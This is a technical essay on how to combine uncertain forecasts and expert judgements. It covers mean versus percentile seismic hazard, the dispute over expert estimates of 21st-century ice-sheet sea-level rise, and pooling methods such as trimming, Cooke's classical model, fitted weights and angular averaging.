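McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that anyone who needs a single hazard curve for a decision should always use the mean. They considered it consistent with modern interpretations of probability, safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. If the branches are rival hypotheses and the weights are their probabilities, then by the law of total probability the mean is the probability of exceeding a given level. The expected damage from exceeding that level is proportional to this probability. The median does not depend on how high the hazard is on the upper branches. If 40% of the weight is on branches that predict a disaster, making it 100 times as likely on those branches leaves the median unchanged.

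A second argument is that the median can depend on how analysts classify uncertainty. They distinguish randomness in nature from lack of knowledge, and only lack of knowledge creates separate branches. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from the National Academies Press, reviews US guidelines for hazard studies and points out that this division depends on the model. For example, strong shaking at a site might have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 if an active fault lies under it and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, with a 10% chance that there is such a fault. Treating the fault as unknown creates two branches, with a median of 1 in 100,000 and a mean of about 1 in 9,200. Another analyst might instead model earthquakes as occurring at random across the region and get a single curve, with both the mean and the median at about 1 in 9,200. The choice of modelling convention changes the median by a factor of 11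 but leaves the mean the same.

This argument seems decisive against basing a design on the median alone. It also applies to the other percentiles.

### The case for percentiles

The mean depends heavily on the width of the tree, and careful teams can disagree about it. Around 1990, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both assessed nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, Allin Cornell found in 1992 that the two studies' median curves for a site were broadly similar, but Livermore's wider spread gave much higher means. Cornell suggested estimating the mean in such studies by multiplying the median by a mean-to-median ratio from better-constrained studies. The disagreement also led to the guidelines that the National Academies Press panel reviewed. Those guidelines acknowledge that some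 users prefer the median for its stability.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), name Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer among the specialists who describe hazard with percentiles. Marzocchi and colleagues defend this practice by questioning whether the law of total probability, which underlies the mean, applies to a logic tree. The law requires branches that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but they say no practitioner believes one branch is the true hazard.

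Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate their argument with two boys, Tim and Tom. Tim has two coins that land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom has three that land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. If the same unknown coin is used throughout, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. Hazard is like the second case, because the branch does not change every year. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore treat the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of possible hazards. Percentiles of that distribution show where the true frequency may lie, and its mean has no special status. They add that testing a model against observations by its mean alone can lead scientists to reject a reliable model.

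The correct probability for the next toss is still 54%, even with a fixed unknown coin, although the coin example is right about long-run frequencies. The spread matters for repeated events because tosses of the same unknown coin are not independent. An engineer deciding how strong to make one building needs the probability of an event, so the mean is appropriate, but a scientist checking a model against decades of records needs the whole distribution.

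The objection that the weights are not probabilities is more serious, because it removes the justification for the mean. But it doesn't justify the median, since percentiles depend on the same weights. Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in a conference abstract also titled *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, acknowledged that percentiles in a logic tree, including the median, have their own theoretical difficulties. If an outlying branch dominates the mean and nobody can defend its weight, the analyst should reconsider the branch or the weight rather than switch to the median, which would suppress the branch whether or not it was right.

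Building codes have mostly adopted the mean. The revised version of the 2023 US model, *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (Altekruse, Powers and Milner, 2026), consists of mean curves and the shaking levels derived from them. *Characterizing Uncertainty in the Canadian National Seismic Hazard Model* reports that Canadian engineers use the mean for most designs, even for critical facilities, but calls for renewed attention to the 84th and higher percentiles.

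The National Academies Press panel gives one reason to look beyond today's mean, which is that new research may raise the estimate after a plant is built. Strengthening a finished plant costs far more than an equally large fall in the estimate would save, so an owner whose design barely meets the safety limit has reason to build in a margin. To show how much the estimate might move, the panel suggests publishing each expert's own mean curve beside the group's. These curves do not depend on how the experts divide randomness from ignorance, and they let the owner see whether one expert's estimate accounts for most of the risk. The panel admits that the curves are an imperfect guide to future estimates, because new evidence may not prove any of the present experts right.

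## A worked dispute: ice sheets and sea-level rise in 2100

Coastal planners need to know how far melting ice sheets could raise the sea this century, but ice-sheet models handle some of the most important processes poorly. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) used expert judgement instead, and put the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' contribution between 2010 and 2100 at 84 cm. *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (De Vries and van de Wal, 2015) reanalysed the same experts' answers and got 53 cm. The two teams weighted the experts differently, combined their answers by different rules and fitted different curves.

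### From 13 experts to 84 cm

Bamber and Aspinall approached 26 experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of those answered again in 2012. They gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for how fast each of three ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100. These were yearly rates, so getting from them to a total rise took several steps:

1. Turn each expert's percentiles into a distribution and mix the distributions, with more weight on experts who did well on four test questions.
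2. Fit a lognormal curve to the mixture's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each ice sheet.
3. Draw a rate for each ice sheet 10,000 times and add the three together. The draws assume a correlation of 0.7 between Greenland and West Antarctica, and −0.2 between East Antarctica and each of the others.
4. Assume that the total rate climbs in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010 to its value in 2100, and add up the years.

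| Rate in 2100, mm a year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 0.66 | 2.44 | 5.97 |
| West Antarctica | 0.19 | 1.56 | 16.94 |
| East Antarctica | −0.84 | 0.22 | 7.58 |
| Total, after steps 2 and 3 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 17.6 |

The 95th percentile of the total rise is then 84 cm, which is 91 years times the average of 0.9 and 17.6 mm a year. The median is 29 cm.

The three ice sheets' 95th percentiles add up to 30.5 mm a year, far more than the total rate's 95th percentile of 17.6 mm, because the ice sheets are unlikely to reach such extremes together. How unlikely depends on the assumed correlations. When de Vries and van de Wal set all the correlations to 1 in their own version of the calculation, the 95th percentile of the total rate rose by more than 5 mm a year, which adds about 23 cm by 2100.

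### Fitting a curve to three percentiles

The exact shape of each curve matters even though the experts stated 95th percentiles, because the 95th percentile of a sum depends on the whole of each distribution, including the part above the highest number anyone stated.

In the lognormal curves used here, the logarithm of (rate − τ) is normal, where τ is the lowest possible rate. Nobody asked the experts for τ. Since the median of a normal distribution is halfway between its 5th and 95th percentiles, the three percentiles of the rate must satisfy

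Q₉₅ = τ + (Q₅₀ − τ)² / (Q₅ − τ).

With West Antarctica's 5th percentile and median held fixed, a tiny change in the minimum can change the 95th percentile a lot. A minimum of −3 mm a year implies a 95th percentile of 3.5, a minimum of 0 implies 12.8, and a minimum of 0.056 implies 16.9, which matches the table.

De Vries and van de Wal solved for the τ that fits all three percentiles of each ice sheet exactly. The 95th percentile of the total rise became 117 cm, while the median stayed at 29 cm. With τ set to −3 for every ice sheet, the 95th percentile was 70 cm. They conclude that anything from about 70 to 120 cm is consistent with the experts' answers. The low end of that range has less support, however, because no lognormal curve with a minimum of −3 can match all three of West Antarctica's percentiles.

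Bamber and Aspinall's curves did not match them either. Their fitted curve gives West Antarctica a 5% chance of exceeding 11 mm a year, although the mixture's 95th percentile was 16.9 mm. They later explained that their software's version of the lognormal needed no separate decision about the minimum, but the result is no less sensitive to the minimum when software chooses it.

Very different curves can pass through the same three points, so an exact fit is not enough to determine the curve. The table shows four curves for West Antarctica, calculated from the percentiles above.

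| Curve | 5th | Median | 75th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, exact fit | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 16.9 | 46 |
| Probability spread evenly between the percentiles, with a maximum of 30 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 27 |
| Normal, same median and same 90% width | −6.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 13 |
| Normal, least-squares fit | −2.1 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 18 |

The first two curves are fully consistent with the experts' mixture, yet their 75th percentiles differ by more than a factor of two, even though that percentile is well inside the range the experts described.

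Anyone who fits curves to three percentiles should compare the fitted percentiles with the original ones. Here, that comparison would have revealed the fall from 16.9 to 11. Repeating the calculation with another type of curve also helps, as does asking the experts for a minimum, a maximum or a 99th percentile. It is even more useful to ask them about the quantity being forecast. De Vries and van de Wal point out that nobody asked these experts to estimate the total rise by 2100. Those estimates would have provided a check on all the later steps.

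### The "consensus" of 53 cm

De Vries and van de Wal's main complaint was that a single distribution hid how much the experts disagreed, especially about the upper limits for Antarctica. A few experts with very high estimates had also received relatively high weights. They therefore gave all 13 experts equal weight and built what they called a consensus distribution:

1. Take the experts' answers for one percentile of one ice sheet, such as West Antarctica's 95th. Plot them in order against the quantiles of a normal distribution and fit a cubic curve, which describes how the answers to that question are spread.
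2. Draw one value from each of the nine curves, giving every ice sheet a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
3. Fit a straight line to each ice sheet's three values on the same kind of plot, which amounts to fitting a normal distribution. Combine the ice sheets using Bamber and Aspinall's correlations, convert the rates to a total rise and record its percentiles.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.

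Each run produces its own 95th percentile for the total rise. Across runs, the median of these 95th percentiles is 53 cm, and the middle half lie between 38 and 77 cm. The 50th percentiles have a median of 35 cm, and the middle half lie between 25 and 51 cm. Removing the highest and lowest answers from the data lowered the median 95th percentile only from 53 to 52 cm.

### Is the consensus a quantile average?

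Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that the consensus distribution was just an unorthodox way of averaging the experts' quantiles, a method with poor statistical accuracy in their collection of expert panels. They also corrected a misunderstanding about the weights. The questionnaire had asked experts to rate their own expertise, but the weights depended only on the test questions.

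Their argument about averaging starts from the fact that the mean of a set of answers is the single number with the smallest total squared distance from them. A cubic a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ equals that mean everywhere if a₀ is the mean and the other coefficients are zero. They conclude that a least-squares fit will always return the average.

This does not describe the fit in step 1, which plots the answers at different values of x. A flat line is therefore the best fit only if the answers show no trend, and sorted answers always rise unless they are all equal. The fitted curve describes a distribution of answers. When x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the curve's mean is a₀ + a₂ but its median is a₀, as long as the curve keeps rising. If a few experts give very high answers, a₂ will usually be positive, so the median will be below the mean.

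The full procedure then redraws the percentiles thousands of times and reports medians of the results. Its central line is therefore closer to a median of the experts' quantiles than to their average. For example, if five experts gave 95th percentiles of 4, 5, 6, 10 and 50 mm a year, the average would be 15 and the median 6. The identity linking quantile averages to harmonic means of densities does not apply to such a median.

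Bamber and colleagues are still right about the broader point. The procedure combines values at each probability level, and its central line, like a quantile average, leaves out how far apart the experts are. Their disagreement appears only in the band around that line, so a planner who reads the 53 cm figure without the band will not see it.

In a rough calculation, three normal distributions represent the low, middle and high runs, with medians of 25, 35 and 51 cm and 95th percentiles of 38, 53 and 77 cm. The middle distribution gives a 5% chance of more than 53 cm. An equal mixture of the three gives 17%, mostly because the high distribution gives 45%. The mixture's 95th percentile is 67 cm, and including the most extreme runs would probably raise that percentile further.

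In *Response to commentary*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) accepted that "consensus distribution" was perhaps the wrong name and said they had wanted to show the range of opinion at each percentile. They said that half the experts were above their central line and half below, which fits a median better than an average. They also objected that only five of the 13 experts had non-negligible weight in the 2013 result, a small group to represent expert opinion.

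In the same response, de Vries and van de Wal tried to reproduce the published equal-weight percentiles by taking the arithmetic mean of the experts' answers. When the numbers did not match, they suspected an error in the published tables. But Bamber and Aspinall had mixed the experts' distributions, and a mixture's percentiles are not averages of its members' percentiles, so the numbers would have differed even if every table was correct. This mistake is easy to make because both rules are called averaging.

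### What accounts for the gap

The difference between 84 and 53 cm can't be attributed to the combining rule alone, because the weights and the fitted curves changed too.

The choice of curves could account for a large part of the difference, even with the same weights and combination rule. If we keep the performance-weighted percentiles and the correlations but replace the exact lognormal curves with normal ones, the 95th percentile of the total rise falls from 117 cm to 104 cm or 70 cm. The 104 cm figure comes from least-squares fits, and the 70 cm figure from normal curves that keep each ice sheet's median and 90% width.

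The effect of the weights is harder to judge. Since some experts with high estimates also had high weights, equal weighting might have lowered the result even in a mixture. In later work by some of the same researchers, equal weighting raised the result. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot study with nine of the 2012 experts, who assumed 3 °C of warming. With the ice-sheet processes treated as independent, the 95th percentile was 112 cm for an equally weighted mixture and 72 cm for a mixture weighted by performance, which used only two of the nine experts.

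In the main 2019 study, the weights made little difference among experts who had passed a minimum standard of accuracy. For 5 °C of warming, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* a 95th percentile of 179 cm for an equal mixture of eight such experts and 170 cm for a performance-weighted one. Isolating the effect of the combination rule in the original dispute would require combining the same curves from all 13 experts in both an equal mixture and an equal quantile average.

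### The 2019 elicitation

The 2019 study repeated the exercise with 22 experts at workshops in the United States and Britain, and fixed several of its weaknesses. The experts estimated cumulative changes in snowfall, melting and ice discharge, rather than the rate in a single year. The researchers replaced the lognormal curves with densities that spread probability evenly between each expert's percentiles, up to a limit 10% beyond the range of all the experts' answers. This avoids choosing a τ, but it also rules out any value far above the highest answer.

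The 2013 study pooled the experts' views of each ice sheet and then added the results. The 2019 study also reversed this order, computing each expert's total first and then mixing the totals. Suppose one expert expects 10 cm from each of three ice sheets and another expects 30 cm from each. Mixing their totals gives a 50% chance of 90 cm. Pooling each ice sheet separately and adding independent draws gives only a 12.5% chance, because most draws use one expert's estimate for some ice sheets and the other's for the rest.

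The experts also estimated how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. In the pilot, the performance-weighted 95th percentile was 72 cm when the processes were treated as independent, 75 cm with ordinary dependence, and 79 cm when the calculation also allowed extremes to occur together.

With 2 °C of warming, the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise in 2100 had a median of 26 cm and a 95th percentile of 81 cm. With 5 °C, the median was 51 cm and the 95th percentile 178 cm. Adding glaciers, the expansion of warming seawater and changes in water stored on land brought the total rise with 5 °C to 111 cm at the median and 238 cm at the 95th percentile. The researchers used a mixture throughout, warning that averaging the quantiles "can give a very overconfident result".

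### Combining models with experts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the 2019 results in its 2021 assessment as one of several alternative projections. It did not merge them all into one distribution, and judged that the methods differed too much to give a 90% range. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) gives a 90% range by combining four of the IPCC's projections. Two are based on groups of ice-sheet models, one on a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse, and one on the 2019 elicitation.

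Their combination, which they call a fusion, averages quantiles with weights that depend on the probability level. Between the 17th and 83rd percentiles, it is the plain quantile average of the two multi-model projections. Outside that range, it shifts steadily towards an outer bound, which above the median is the highest of the four projections at each level. At the 95th percentile, the outer bound has 71% of the weight. Under high emissions, the 95th percentile is 2.3 m for the bound and 1.9 m for the fusion. The fusion's median is 0.8 m and its 5th percentile is 0.5 m. Grandey and colleagues also cite a 2022 high-end estimate of 1.6 m by van de Wal and colleagues.

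Grandey and colleagues combined quantiles rather than using a mixture because they trust the multi-model projections in the centre of the distribution and want the other two to inform the tails. The fusion avoids the thin tails of an ordinary quantile average, but only by taking the most extreme projection at each level. A fifth projection, however implausible, could widen the outer bound but never narrow it.

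A mixture would require an explicit judgement about how likely each projection is to be right. The four projections give chances of 2% to 51% that sea level will rise by more than 1 m under high emissions, and the fusion gives 16%. A mixture of only the lowest and highest projections would also give 16% if the highest had a weight of 29%. People can debate that weight directly, whereas the fusion leaves it implicit in the choice of weighting function.

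ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises an April 2026 study reporting that ice-sheet models still cannot adequately capture some processes and that projections may therefore be too low. If so, the models' projections differ from the experts' because of different assumptions about which processes matter, as well as estimation error. That is a reason to keep the high projections as separate possibilities in a mixture.

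## Setting weights and correcting the spread

The two sea-level teams gave the same 13 experts different weights, and neither could check its weights against the outcome, which won't be known until 2100. Many analysts have more evidence, such as the experts' answers to test questions or years of past forecasts. The amount of past data largely determines which adjustments are worth making.

### With no track record

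An analyst who knows nothing about the forecasters' records has no reason to favour any of them, so equal weights are the usual choice. They need no data and cannot go out of date, but they depend on who counts as a separate forecaster. If three teams that run the same model are counted separately, that model gets three shares of the weight.

The analyst can still adjust the spread. In *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl proposed two ways to do this. Exterior trimming removes the forecasts with the lowest and highest means and mixes the rest, which narrows the result. Interior trimming removes the forecasts with means near the middle, which widens it. The analyst can also trim separately at each number of cases, by sorting the forecasters' cumulative probabilities and dropping the outermost or innermost ones before averaging.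 Hora and colleagues, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), instead take the median of the cumulative probabilities at each value.

Suppose five forecasters give normal distributions for next month's cases, each with a standard deviation of 10. Their means are 90, 95, 100, 110 and 155.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of all five | 110 | 25.5 | 14% |
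| Exterior trimming (without 90 and 155) | 101.7 | 11.8 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Interior trimming (without 100) | 112.5 | 27.5 | 17% |
| Median of the five curves | 100 | 10 | 1 in 3.5 million |

If the fifth forecaster made a mistake, exterior trimming corrects the forecast. But if that forecaster alone has heard about an outbreak, trimming removes the only useful warning, and readers of the trimmed forecast cannot tell that it existed. The median discards even more, because if two of the five forecasters expected 155 cases, the median curve would still be that of a forecaster who expected 110 or fewer. Exterior trimming and the median therefore suit disagreement caused by noise, but they are dangerous when a minority may be right.

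Interior trimming is for panels whose members are overconfident and agree too closely for a mixture to widen the forecast enough. It can't help much if, for example, five forecasters' means all lie between 98 and 102, because the outermost forecasts it keeps are then almost as close together as the rest.

The median is practical when forecasters report only quantiles. Taylor and Meng prove that, for an odd number of forecasters, the median of the quantiles at each probability level gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities at each value. The analyst can therefore use the reported numbers as they are.

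Hora and colleagues showed that the median of calibrated forecasts is still too wide, though less so than their mixture. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* (Grushka-Cockayne, Jose and Lichtendahl, 2017) reports that when forecasts are overconfident, the median's intervals can be too narrow and contain the outcome too rarely, while the mixture's contain it too often. The paper recommends a trimmed mixture as a compromise, and finds that trimming can significantly improve the accuracy of random forests, which combine hundreds of overconfident statistical models called regression trees. Without past data, however, the analyst has to guess how much to trim.

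### With test questions: Cooke's classical model

Test questions provide some evidence about experts who have no forecasting record. In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert gives percentiles for about ten quantities from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) explains how to turn the answers into weights for a mixture.

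The first score measures statistical accuracy. If the experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, each true value falls into one of four intervals. For an accurate expert, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares pₖ, the observed shares sₖ and the number of questions N. The analyst computes

2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

which is 0 for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, which comes from a chi-square distribution (with three degrees of freedom for four intervals).

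The second score measures informativeness, or how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value. If gₖ is the share of that range covered by interval k, the score is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/gₖ),

averaged over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the width of the interval roughly doubles the score.

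Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores, but an expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. In this example with ten questions, the cut-off is 0.05.

| | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Typical percentiles | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 56% |
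| Expert 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 44% |
| Expert 3 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert 3 is the most informative, but six of the ten true values fell outside that expert's 90% intervals. Even without the cut-off, expert 3's weight would be only 0.4%. By design, experts cannot make up for bad accuracy by giving narrow intervals, because accuracy scores within a panel differ by orders of magnitude, while informativeness usually differs by a factor of less than three.

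The cut-off is used because it makes honest reporting the experts' best strategy in the long run, but the theory doesn't determine its value. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01. Others choose the value that gives the finished mixture the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. According to Cooke, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Cooke rejects the CRPS as a basis for weights because it lets sharpness make up for inaccuracy. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An expert who always says "evenly between 0 and 0.7" rules out 30% of the true values, and one who always says "evenly between 0.3 and 0.7" rules out 60%. Both experts have an expected CRPS of 0.197.

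### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke compared performance-weighted and equally weighted mixtures in 58 expert studies from 2006 to 2021. Performance weights gave higher statistical accuracy in 45 of them and a higher product of the two scores in 53. But these comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the mixtures, which favours performance weights.

The gain was also mostly in informativeness, which typically more than doubled. If an accuracy score below 0.05 counts as a failure, performance weights and equal weights each failed in three studies. The equal mixtures were therefore acceptable by this standard, but wider than they needed to be. In the 2019 ice-sheet study, for example, performance weights raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.94 and informativeness from 0.55 to 0.93.

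A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the mixtures on the others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi did this in 2021 and found that performance weights did better than equal weights. If the two methods were equivalent, a result this strong would occur about twice in ten million attempts. This is good evidence that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others. The test doesn't measure how well the weights work for the quantities the studies were about, because those outcomes usually aren't known in time.

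Another test shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random selection of the real experts' answers. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But averaged over the 58 studies, the average accuracy score in a real panel was higher than in about three quarters of its shuffled versions. Luck would produce a result this strong less than once in 100 billion attempts. Cooke estimates that the experts may still have been equally good in a fifth to a quarter of the panels.

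Cooke, who devised the method, acknowledges substantial weaknesses in it. Ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. An expert whose 90% intervals miss four values out of ten, two above and two below, still scores 0.10 and passes a cut-off of 0.05.

More questions would make it easier to identify bad experts but would not produce sensible weights for good ones. With many questions, a perfectly accurate expert's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts take the test, there is an even chance that, by luck alone, one will score at least twice as high as the other and get about twice the weight.

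The method is therefore more convincing for excluding bad experts than for ranking the others. The shuffling test supports this, because the hardest feature of the real panels to reproduce by shuffling was how badly the worst expert did. The 2019 ice-sheet study also supports it, because the weights mattered little among experts who had passed a minimum standard. An analyst with ten test questions could reasonably drop the experts who fail and weight the rest equally.

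Test questions also have to resemble the real question. An expert who knows last decade's ice measurements well may have no special insight into how an ice sheet behaves after 5 °C of warming, and the weights don't show when this is the case.

### With a long record: fitted weights

An analyst with many past forecasts can choose the weights that would have given the best average score, but the improvement over equal weights is often tiny.

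Suppose two forecasters make unbiased, independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11. The best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances, or 55% and 45%. They give the combined centre an error variance of 54.8, which is 0.9% lower than the 55.3 from equal weights. But the analyst must estimate these weights, and with N past forecasts the estimation error adds about 54.8/N to the variance on average. Fitted weights therefore do worse on average than equal weights until the analyst has about 110 past forecasts. With ten forecasters there are nine weights to estimate, so the proportional increase in variance is about nine times as large.

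Fitted weights help more when some forecasters are much worse than others. Taylor and Meng combined forecasts of hourly electricity prices from simple statistical methods. One method used only the prices from the last 28 days, and its CRPS was 46% higher than that of the next method. In a mixture of the two, weights based on past CRPS improved the score by 6% over equal weights. In a mixture of four methods, the improvement was 2%.

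A simple safeguard is to make each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's past penalty, as Taylor and Meng did with forecasts of Covid deaths. This ignores correlations between forecasters, but a few lucky weeks cannot produce extreme weights. When a forecaster had fewer than five past forecasts, Taylor and Meng used the average penalty of the others.

Fitted weights also reflect which forecasters duplicate one another, and the overlap can change. Gneiting and Ranjan combined eight temperature forecasts for Seattle-Tacoma Airport, each from the same weather model with starting data from a different source. One forecast got a weight of zero and another got 39%, although the same US agency supplied the data for both. The first got no weight because the second made it redundant, not because it was useless. If the agency changed one of its systems, the old weights could be badly wrong.

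### Correcting the width of a mixture

A mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide, so the analyst may need to narrow it. Gneiting and Ranjan study two ways to do this.

The spread-adjusted mixture shrinks or stretches each forecast around its own median before mixing:

G(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁰((x − μᵢ)/c),

where μᵢ is forecaster i's median and Fᵢ⁰ is that forecaster's cumulative curve after shifting it to have a median of 0. If c = 0.8, each forecast keeps 80% of its width. If c = 1, the result is the ordinary mixture, and a larger c widens it.

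The medians stay where they are, which limits the correction. For forecasters A and B, the variance becomes 62.5c² + 100, so no value of c can bring the standard deviation below 10. A very small c produces two spikes, at 100 and 120. The method therefore works best when the forecasters' medians are close together compared with the widths of their distributions.

The beta-transformed mixture changes the finished mixture instead:

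G(x) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)),

where B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its only job here is to turn one probability into another.

- If α and β are both 1, nothing changes.
- If they are equal and above 1, cumulative probabilities move away from 50%, much as in extremizing, and the forecast narrows. If they are equal and below 1, it widens.
- Raising α alone moves the forecast towards higher values, and raising β alone moves it towards lower ones.

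With both parameters at 1.47, for example, a cumulative probability of 5% becomes 2%, so the mixture's 90% interval now contains 96% of the probability. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if the forecasts together cover the same range as the outcomes, some choice of α and β always gives the right spread, as measured by the variance of Z (the cumulative probability at the outcome). The spread-adjusted mixture doesn't have this guarantee.

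Gneiting and Ranjan fitted both methods to 500 days of the Seattle-Tacoma forecasts by maximising the average logarithm of the density at the actual temperature. The best c was 0.77, and α and β were both 1.47. Over the next 559 days, the corrections reduced the forecasts' typical standard deviation from 2.15 °C to about 1.8 °C and raised the density at the actual temperature by about 5%. Fitting the weights jointly with a common width for all eight forecasts did equally well.

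All these forecasts were still somewhat too wide in the test period. The variance of Z should have been 0.083, but it was 0.057 for the mixture and about 0.07 for the corrected forecasts. A fitted correction assumes that the forecasters will stay as overconfident or underconfident as they were in the fitting period, but here the individual forecasts went from roughly the right width in that period to too wide in the test period.

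Correcting the spread may help little even with a long record. Gneiting and Ranjan also fitted the corrections to 4,133 days of US share returns, and the average log score in the test period rose only from 3.469 to 3.470. The plain mixture already had nearly the right width. They suggest that the plain mixture may be the best choice when data are scarce, despite its theoretical faults.

If some forecasters' distributions are far too narrow and others' are far too wide, a single correction cannot suit them all. Gneiting and Ranjan expect that correcting each distribution before combining them will help in such cases. The mixture may then need its own correction.

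### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng's angular averaging is a compromise between the mixture's vertical averaging and the quantile average's horizontal averaging. The analyst draws a straight line that slopes down to the right across all the cumulative curves, then averages the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the points where it crosses them. Repeating this with parallel lines traces the combined curve.

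For A and B, a line that falls from a probability of 100% at 100 cases to 0% at 120 cases crosses A's curve at 105.7 cases and 71.5%, and B's at 115.9 cases and 20.6%. The average of these two points is 110.8 cases and 46%. At 110.8 cases, the mixture would give 45% and the quantile average 54%.

An angle of 0° gives the quantile average and 90° gives the mixture. The combined distribution does not change evenly between these two angles. When Taylor and Meng averaged two well-separated normal forecasts, the result had a single peak until the angle exceeded about 85°. The effect of a given angle also depends on the units of the horizontal axis, so Taylor and Meng first rescale that axis to a length of 1.

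The analyst needs past data to choose the angle, but the angle is only one number. Taylor and Meng tested the method on the Covid forecasts, which predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead for the 50 US states, the District of Columbia and the whole country. They used ten weeks of forecasts for the first fit and refitted every week for the remaining 74. The table shows how much each method reduced the average penalty compared with an equally weighted mixture, as measured by a score close to the CRPS.

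| Method | Fitted to past data | All 52 series | US total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | Nothing | −5.0% | 5.5% |
| Median | Nothing | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Mixture with exterior trimming | Share to trim | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Mixture with interior trimming | Share to trim | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Weighted mixture | Weights | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Beta-transformed weighted mixture | Weights, α and β | −1.4% | 14.6% |
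| Angular average, angle fixed at 67.5° | Nothing | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Angular average, fitted angle | Angle | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Weighted angular average | Weights and angle | 2.7% | 11.6% |

The beta-transformed mixture was the best method for the US total but did worse than the plain mixture overall, as one would expect when two extra parameters are fitted to short records. Fitting the angle separately for each series did no better than fixing it at 67.5°, although nobody could have known in advance that 67.5° would do well. The median needed no fitting and beat the equally weighted angular average. Most differences across the 52 series are so small that a new team could reasonably use the median or trim a few outlying forecasts.

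Angular averaging also made little difference for forecasts from economic surveys. It improved on the mixture by 0.6% for US growth and 1.6% for US inflation, matched it for euro area growth and inflation, and did 0.9% worse for euro area unemployment. The best angle for US inflation rose from 0° to about 50° over the years, so an angle fitted to past data would have lagged behind.

The electricity prices provide the strongest evidence because the test covered four years of daily forecasts. With three methods and equal weights, angular averaging improved on the mixture by only 0.6%, but the gain was statistically significant for 16 of the 24 hours, and angular averaging was never significantly worse. It therefore seems to offer a small, reliable gain to someone with a year or more of daily data. In all three studies, it did particularly well in the tails.

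### Weights and angles that vary along the distribution

One forecaster may be good at predicting typical months and another at predicting extreme ones. Fakoor and colleagues therefore favour letting the weights in a quantile average differ by probability level. This can produce an impossible forecast, in which a quantile is lower than one at a smaller probability. If B has 90% of the weight at the 80% level but only 10% at the 90% level, the combined 80% quantile is 122.6 cases and the combined 90% quantile is 114.2. The analyst then has to restrict the weights or rearrange the quantiles so that they rise with probability.

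This flexibility also requires a lot of data. Combining ten forecasters who each report 23 quantiles means estimating 207 free weights, and few outcomes fall in the tails, where varying the weights matters most.

Yu and colleagues vary the angle of averaging instead. In the Covid data, whether quantile averaging or the mixture did better depended on the state and the part of the distribution. In Kentucky, for example, quantile averaging did better at low probability levels and the mixture at high ones, while the reverse was true in New Hampshire. Their method, radial averaging, draws lines that fan out from a point, so averaging can be nearly horizontal in one tail and turn gradually to vertical in the other. The version they tested can switch direction up to three times, but it has only two numbers to fit because the position of a single point determines all the switches.

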